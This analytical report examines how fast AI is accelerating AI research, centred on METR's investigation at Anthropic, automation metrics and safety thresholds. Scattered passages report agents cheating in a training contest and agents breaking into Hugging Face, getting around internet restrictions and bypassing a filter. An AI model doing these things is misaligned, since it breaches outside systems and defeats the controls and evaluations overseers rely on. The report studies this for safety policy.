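The expenditure horizon can measure higher levels of capability than a pass-or-fail test, and it includes the cost of computing power. It also avoids some problems with other comparisons. METR (2026) points out that comparing models at a very high budget works only if their scores eventually level off, and that the cost of reaching a fixed score is undefined for a model that never reaches it. But the expenditure horizon also has a ceiling, because if an agent were cheaper than people at every budget, the two cost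 curves would never cross and METR would have no figure to report. The measure also depends on prices, so a company could raise its model's horizon by charging less for it.

The NanoGPT results are weak evidence of how fast AI companies can now improve their models. METR didn't test the newest models, and it measured agents working alone, although researchers usually work with agents. A contest with one well-defined goal is also much simpler than choosing what to research. The agents cheated here as well, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR's results are most useful as a baseline for comparing later models on the same task.

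### Tracking automation inside a company

Another way around saturated tests is to measure how much of the research AI systems are already doing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. Some are improved versions of existing evidence, such as staff surveys and randomised trials that compare people with AI systems. Others use records that a company could keep as it works:

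| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less writing code, more checking AI's work | The company has moved to a different kind of project |
| Number of researchers | Research continues with fewer people | The company has cut weaker projects |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour | A rising share for computing power | Chips have become more expensive |
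| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI systems influence more important choices | Staff have started recording such use more carefully |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Fewer actions need human approval | The company has become more careless |

Chan and colleagues think several metrics are needed, because each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. For example, if AI systems were making more of the important decisions while people found more defects in the systems' work, that would be a serious concern even if benchmark scores had stopped changing. Some metrics could reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share those only with auditors or key officials, or that governments publish industry-wide totals.

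Records like these won't saturate the way a test does, but they can show automation only after it has begun. A company that gave a much more capable model to its researchers today would see little change in headcount or spending for months. Time records and permissions would probably change sooner.

They can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this probably means coding agents more than double the output of individual researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that at least one of those two conditions is false, or much of the extra code isn't useful.

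### Is saturation itself a warning?

The first model to pass a test that experts thought was hard provides some evidence of danger, but a pass is weaker evidence once most harmless models pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that every model with the ability passes a rule-out test. If half of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the probability of danger to 18%. If 95% of them pass, it raises the probability only to 10.5%. So when a tenth model passes, testers have hardly more reason for alarm than they had before the test, unless they have other evidence of danger.

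How quickly a test saturates can be just as misleading. METR's January suite looked nearly saturated within weeks, but the best model in its January results already had a horizon of over five hours, only about 1.6 doublings below a 16-hour ceiling. Even if horizons doubled every seven months, the suite would have lasted less than a year. Testers can't conclude from fast saturation that progress has sped up unless they know how much room the test had at the start, and they need a trend to work that out.

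Saturation is a stronger reason for precaution when a company relies on the test to justify going without a safeguard. The model may be no more dangerous than before, but the company has lost its evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary. Anthropic described the saturation of its research suite as the expected outcome for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. A company that expects a test to saturate can decide in advance what will replace it and which safeguards to add if the replacement isn't ready.

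## Is AI causing the acceleration? METR's investigation at Anthropic

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's research tests had saturated, so they could no longer show whether its models were speeding up its research. The company's capability index could show that progress had sped up, but not why. This matters because faster progress is a sign of takeoff only if AI is driving it.

Suppose two companies have each doubled their pace of progress. One hired many more researchers and will have to hire again to speed up further. The other gave its researchers a better AI model. If that model starts the feedback loop behind a takeoff, the pace can rise again without anyone deciding to raise it. Both companies now have half as much time to prepare for any given capability, but only the second should expect to have even less time next year.

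### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

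According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, the investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also saw headcounts, records of which employees contributed to which advances, internal surveys, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

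The investigators worked most closely with two Anthropic employees who, they believe, know more than anyone else there about measuring this kind of acceleration. These two collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's analysis. Outsiders could hardly have understood the records without their help, but METR therefore relied on the company's own experts to interpret them.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect than it found. Research tends to yield less as more effort goes into it, and progress also depends on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff moved away from their expectations because of the evidence, which is somewhat reassuring about their judgement.

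### Is Anthropic really improving its models twice as fast?

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a way to check the result.

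This figure is a judgement based on all the evidence, most of which is secret. The best public support for it is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that under other reasonable analyses, the central estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

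The result also depends on unreleased models, which raised it from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, as Infobae reports. METR published these models' scores under codenames, so anyone can redraw the chart. The forum user dprkay (2026) did so with an AI model's help in *dprkay's Shortform* and noticed that two of the unreleased points share dates with public models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the two unreleased models add less independent evidence than two entirely new models would.

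The same user found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. On this account, part of the year's gain came from a single jump, but there was also a lasting acceleration. The user agrees that METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope.

METR acknowledges that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. On the redrawn chart, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. If 20 points a year were normal for Anthropic, the ratio would be 1.45. Whatever the baseline, people preparing safeguards have to plan for the current pace.

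The index also favours work that a computer can check. Naam's objection that real research is much messier than benchmarks applies here, but he could not test it on Anthropic. He says he used little of the company's data because it has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified tasks. It also says it may have understated the speed-up, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

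METR investigated only one company. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR had no comparable access to other companies, so their strongest unreleased models are presumably missing from the comparison. These results don't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but a feedback loop needs only one company, so a lower average across the industry is not very reassuring.

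### Separating AI from other causes

METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power to train its models every year, but METR found that this growth had not sped up. Growth at the same rate as before can help explain why the models kept improving, but not why they began to improve faster.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. 80,000 Hours says a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a major research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's finding in April that people had made the main advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI. AI's contribution then grew, and by October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps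 about 80%.

To illustrate the 80% figure, suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled, but would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, or 80%, and has multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

The shares do not have to add up to 100%. In this example, AI without the other improvements would have raised the pace to 1.67, so removing the other improvements would eliminate a third of the total gain. The two shares add up to 113% because each cause makes the other more effective. For example, a new training method may help a company more if its AI agents can quickly try it out on many problems. A percentage share is therefore less informative about the cause than an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI.

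The direct evidence for AI's role comes mainly from people at Anthropic. METR found their interviews and survey answers consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people, and that it made few contributions entirely by itself. This makes the cause hard to isolate. If AI lets a researcher try four ideas in a week instead of one, and the fourth works, both the researcher and the AI system contributed to the result.

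Anthropic could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some projects to teams that may use only a model from 2025, then comparing their progress with that of other teams over several months. This could set the company back against its competitors, and it wouldn't measure any benefit that one team gets from another's AI-assisted work. But even a small trial would provide evidence that doesn't depend on people guessing what they would have achieved without the tools.

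### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. METR says that in the public version Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

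Outsiders can examine the index scores and the average survey answers, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure or METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The public therefore knows much more about how fast the scores have risen than about the cause, and finding the cause was the main reason to investigate inside the company.

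Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The information is also commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

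The argument about a roadmap is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding the evidence from every other qualified reader. A second group of evaluators, or a government body, could review the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed. A second review would be especially useful because METR says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

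### From faster workers to faster progress

Much of the evidence about AI's role is about how productive it makes individual researchers, but the threshold is about the pace of progress. Calculating AI's effect on that pace from productivity gains requires an estimate of how much the researchers' extra work improves models.

Suppose a research team can write the code for 10 experiments a week, has enough chips to run 15, and can analyse 30. If AI makes the team four times as fast at writing code, the team can prepare 40 experiments but can still run only 15, so it completes 1.5 times as many as before. Progress may rise by less than that, because some of the additional experiments will test less promising ideas.

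A power law is a simple way to express the relationship:

$$\text{increase in pace} = (\text{increase in productivity})^{\varepsilon}$$

Both increases are multiples, so 2 means a doubling. The exponent *ε* is 1 if progress rises in proportion to productivity and 0 if extra productivity doesn't help at all. Taking logarithms gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(\text{increase in pace})}{\ln(\text{increase in productivity})}$$

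In April, Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but people disagreed about how much this would speed up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a real fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.19.

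The table applies both exponents to staff estimates from three dates, ending with the 12-fold gain they reported in October. The figure for Claude Mythos 5 is half that, according to The Indian Express.

| Model staff were using | Reported productivity | Pace if *ε* is 0.4 | Pace if *ε* is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Mythos 5 | 6 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
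| Best internal model, October | 12 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

So if staff estimate their own productivity correctly, one conversion implies that AI doubled the pace of progress months ago, while the other implies that it is still well short of doubling it. METR's figures don't show which exponent is right. If AI has multiplied the pace by 1.67, a 12-fold gain in productivity implies an exponent of 0.21, close to Anthropic's. But if staff overestimate how much AI helps them and the true gain is 3.6-fold, the same increase in pace implies an exponent of 0.4.

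Better productivity figures would therefore help a great deal. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic didn't say what it had asked its staff or how long they had spent answering. It suggests that the company define the speed-up precisely and publish the considered views of senior people such as Jared Kaplan, another founder.

Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with surveys. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise in merged code and concluded that coding agents more than double each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one simple version, a researcher's output depends on code, with weight $a$, and on other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by $8^a$, which is 2 if $a$ is 1/3 and 2.8 if $a$ is 1/2.

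Even a real doubling of each researcher's output would make progress only 1.3 or 1.14 times as fast, depending on the exponent. Kwa's result therefore supports the claim that AI is helping considerably, but it is also compatible with Anthropic being far below its threshold.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a confidential version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the confidential version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR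 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This criticism is fair, because no existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic had a larger margin than the company itself believed. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

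On the same day as its main findings, METR published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", as Zvi reports.

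Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. One reading requires the overall pace to have doubled, with AI as the probable main cause. METR's central estimates satisfy that reading. A stricter reading requires AI's own contribution to double the pace. The next table shows what METR's range implies for the stricter reading if AI accounts for 80% of the increase:

| Overall pace compared with the old one | Pace without the extra help from AI | Increase due to AI |
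|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.67 times |
| 2.7 times | 1.34 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

On the stricter reading, Anthropic would cross the threshold only at an overall pace of about 2.7 times its earlier one, near the top of METR's range. But AI tools were already helping researchers between March 2024 and October 2025. If those tools made progress 1.2 times as fast then, the total speedup from AI in October 2026 would be 1.67 × 1.2, or about 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on whether the comparison is with its earlier pace or with an imaginary company that uses no AI.

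*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its position within days. In an amended prospectus for its share sale, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

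As Zinner notes, the last two documents can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The determination also avoids a weakness in Anthropic's earlier approach, which could detect a model's effect on research only through its successors. A forecast gives more warning, but it requires the company to trust its own predictions, which are even harder for outsiders to check than past results.

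Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but they may disagree about when. If the July models had already crossed it, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late. The delay did little harm if METR is right that those models posed a low risk. But at double its old pace, the company made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in eight months.

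### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has caused a doubling, the pace may not double again. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper on this problem. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

The power law gives a rough idea of what self-sustaining acceleration would require. Suppose AI systems improve by enough to double researchers' productivity. That raises the pace by a factor of $2^{\varepsilon}$. Meanwhile, researchers have used up some of the easier ideas, which by itself would slow progress by some factor *d*. After one such round, the pace has changed by

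$$\frac{2^{\varepsilon}}{d}$$

If the result is above 1, each round makes the next one faster, even with no more chips or staff. This happens if *d* is below 1.32 with Redwood Research's implied exponent of 0.4, or below 1.14 with Anthropic's 0.19.

If *d* is 1.2, the pace rises by 10% in each round with the higher exponent and is 1.6 times as fast after five rounds. With the lower exponent, it falls by 5% in each round and is about a fifth slower after five. A company could observe the same AI-caused doubling today in both cases. Extra chips could keep the pace rising even with the lower exponent, but then the growth would depend on how quickly the company could buy them.

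The exponent might also change. While AI mainly assists people, the company can use only as much AI work as its staff have time to handle. If AI systems start to run whole projects, that limit weakens, and further gains in their ability could have a larger effect. METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff gave some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the work still left to people is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

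METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, it has little confidence in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's records of staff numbers, experiments and algorithmic efficiency could help others estimate how quickly research is getting harder (*d* in the formula), but those records are still private. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

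## Which signals have led to action

When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, it said it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. Supporters of fixed thresholds would have hoped for action, because they argue that a threshold makes a company carry out a response it has already chosen. People who track trends argue that a trend gives companies and governments time to prepare. The events of 2025 and 2026 are a rough test of both claims, although nearly all the events concern just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

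The table also includes incidents, in which an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised.

| Date | Signal | Type | Response | Did the signal cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 has crossed its weapons threshold | Threshold | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber | Threshold | The safeguards that its framework requires before release | Yes |
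| February 2026 | Anthropic finds its automated-research threshold harder to rule out | Threshold | Anthropic rewrites its policy and weakens its pledge to pause | Unclear; the company cited competition |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview scores above the old trend | Trend | Anthropic investigates and keeps using the model | Yes, but only the investigation |
| June 2026 | Time horizons double every four months | Trend | Anthropic calls for a way to pause jointly | Partly, and no joint pause followed |
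| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | OpenAI pauses part of its training | Mostly |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI suspects, then confirms, Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Threshold | Tighter internal controls and limited access | Yes |
| September 2026 | AI progress has been faster since the summer | Trend, alongside incidents | Amodei calls for a slowdown and offers access to outside evaluators | Partly |
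| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents get around restrictions on their internet access | Incident | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Yes |
| November 2026 | METR reports a doubled pace | Trend | Anthropic says it has met its threshold, then delays its next model | Unclear |

### What made companies pause

Thresholds had their clearest effect on how companies protected particular models. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make weapons. Anthropic counts these safeguards among its policy's successes, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own.

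OpenAI's response to Astra is another example. After warning in August that the model might have Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. When further tests confirmed the abilities, OpenAI restricted the full version to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold almost certainly caused these limits, because they apply to the ability it describes. But it didn't prevent the release, which began two days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

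The broader pauses in training followed incidents. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI had warned about Astra's abilities shortly before announcing the pause, so the break-in was probably not the only cause. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models breached outside organisations during tests.

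In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. AP linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites, while OpenAI cited an agent that had bypassed a filter during training and reached an outside chatbot. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something an AI system had done rather than to a test score or a trend.

Incidents have this effect because a company can't argue that its controls worked when an agent has just got past them, whereas it can dispute whether a test result means that a model is dangerous. The company also learns from an incident what to fix, so the pause can end once the fix is made. But it learns of the danger only after something has gone wrong, and the next failure might be much worse.

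This record probably understates how often trends have led to action. A company that restricts a model because of a threshold usually says so, but a manager who hires security staff early because AI is progressing quickly may never mention that reason.

### How a company can weaken a threshold

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this commitment as a binary trigger. The company replaced it with more flexible responses in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

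Anthropic was also finding it harder that month to rule out that its models had reached its automated-research threshold, so a sceptic would say that it dropped the pledge because it might soon have to keep it. The two explanations are compatible, since a pledge to pause puts a company at a competitive disadvantage mainly when the company expects to have to pause. The timing shows how a threshold can stop constraining a company just as the company approaches it, though it doesn't prove that the approaching threshold caused the rewrite.

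Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise, but argues that people had relied on the old policy when they made important decisions. He reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks its strongest parts are the regular risk reports, the published roadmap of safety goals and the points at which senior executives, the board or the company's oversight trust can veto a big advance in capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite from inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

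In November, by contrast, the policy's flexible wording let Anthropic declare the threshold met sooner. The threshold is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, so a forecast was enough. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have kept waiting for more data.

Meeting the threshold did not require a halt. Zinner explains that the policy calls for recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

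The public learned of the determination from a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be more candid. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

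### When people notice a trend and carry on

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited the faster doubling of time horizons. It called for a system that would let leading laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic rejected pausing alone because that would only change who was in the lead.

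Because no such system existed, the warning didn't require Anthropic to change anything, and the company released Claude Opus 5 the following month. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubted that Anthropic meant the warning. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

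In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The Indian Express describes his call as a response to the hacking incidents. Both signals probably contributed, because the incidents showed that the safeguards were inadequate and the trend showed there was less time to improve them.

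One result was that six METR researchers began working with employee-like access to Anthropic's new models in mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the article also says that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after Anthropic called for a slowdown. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators' access is narrower than originally promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

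### What followed METR's November report

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. He also said Anthropic had arranged the investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so in that sense the trend led to action before anyone had confirmed its cause.

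Outsiders can't tell how much METR's work influenced the decision behind the threshold announcement. The announcement came five days after METR's report, but Anthropic had warned investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had seen METR's findings before they were public.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move or hire more than 100 others.

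Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of a company slowing its own work without an incident, though it came eleven weeks after Amodei's first call. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the effect on the overall pace is modest. If Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in a year, losing six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 years' worth. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because much of its research can continue during the delay.

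Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 20% faster than the previous one did. A 14-day wait would then reduce the average speed of research by about 4%. Amodei wants a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would reduce that speed by 17% to 24%. With a 90-day wait, a model would have at least one successor before researchers could use it to advance capabilities.

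METR's report is harder to connect to what other companies and governments did. The Paris declaration came four days after the report, but a text with so many signatories must have been largely settled before then. OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds later in November, but it had already asked in June for a federal framework to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026).

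In the United States, Zvi urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, but Casar was replying to Amodei's second essay.

### Using a trend to set the date and a threshold to set the duty

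A company can combine the two signals by using the trend to decide when to test and start building safeguards, and the threshold to decide what it must do once a model crosses it. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes part of this design. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign divide serious risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

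Suppose a company needs nine months to build the safeguards for the next tier. In January 2027 it forecasts that a model will reach that tier between January 2028 and January 2029, with July 2028 as the middle estimate. The table shows what happens if it starts work nine months before each of these dates:

| Date the company plans for | Work starts | Safeguards ready | If the model arrives in January 2028 | If the model arrives in January 2029 |
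|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end, January 2028 | April 2027 | January 2028 | On time | 12 months early |
| Middle, July 2028 | October 2027 | July 2028 | 6 months late | 6 months early |
| Slow end, January 2029 | April 2028 | January 2029 | 12 months late | On time |

The company should start in April 2027, nine months before the earliest date in the range. If progress is slow, the company will have paid for safeguards a year before it needed them, but that is usually a less serious mistake than starting too late.

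The forecast may still be wrong. Suppose new results in July 2027 move the fast end of the range up to November 2027, earlier than first forecast. A company that started in April will finish in January 2028, two months after the earliest date on which a model might cross the threshold. A company that had planned for the middle estimate and starts in July, as soon as the results come out, will finish in April 2028, five months after that date.

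If a model crosses the threshold in November, before the safeguards are ready, the company must not use or release it until they are. The forecasting error then delays the company but doesn't leave a dangerous model unprotected. A two-month wait is also much easier to accept than a five-month one when competitors are only a few months behind. Starting work on safeguards early therefore makes the company more likely to keep its promise, which addresses the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge.

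The time needed to build a safeguard is uncertain too. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company gave itself until 1 January 2027, a little over ten months, and finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. It had been only moderately confident of succeeding. The research could just as easily have overrun, so a company should plan for the fast end of its capability forecast and the slow end of its safeguard estimate. If the safeguards in the example could take eleven months instead of nine, work should start in February 2027.

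The company also has to define the fast end. If it chooses a date with a 10% chance that the model arrives earlier, it accepts a 10% risk of being late. With four thresholds and independent errors, the risk of being late for at least one would be 34%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one speed-up could bring several thresholds closer, but the overall risk would probably still be higher than 10%.

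Amodei's proposed law would move some of these decisions from the company to a qualified government agency, which would set capability thresholds and could block the training or release of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. He still opposes a general pause, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay doesn't propose specific thresholds, so it leaves the most contentious decision to the agency. According to Punto Informatico, a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though President Trump could veto it.

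Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but worries that a company could easily satisfy the letter of the requirement while hiding its real risks. Forecasts have the same weakness, because a company that wants to postpone an expensive safeguard can predict that the next tier is far away. But a regulator can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. If a company's models kept reaching the next tier before the earliest date it had forecast, the regulator would have good grounds to make it start work on safeguards earlier.
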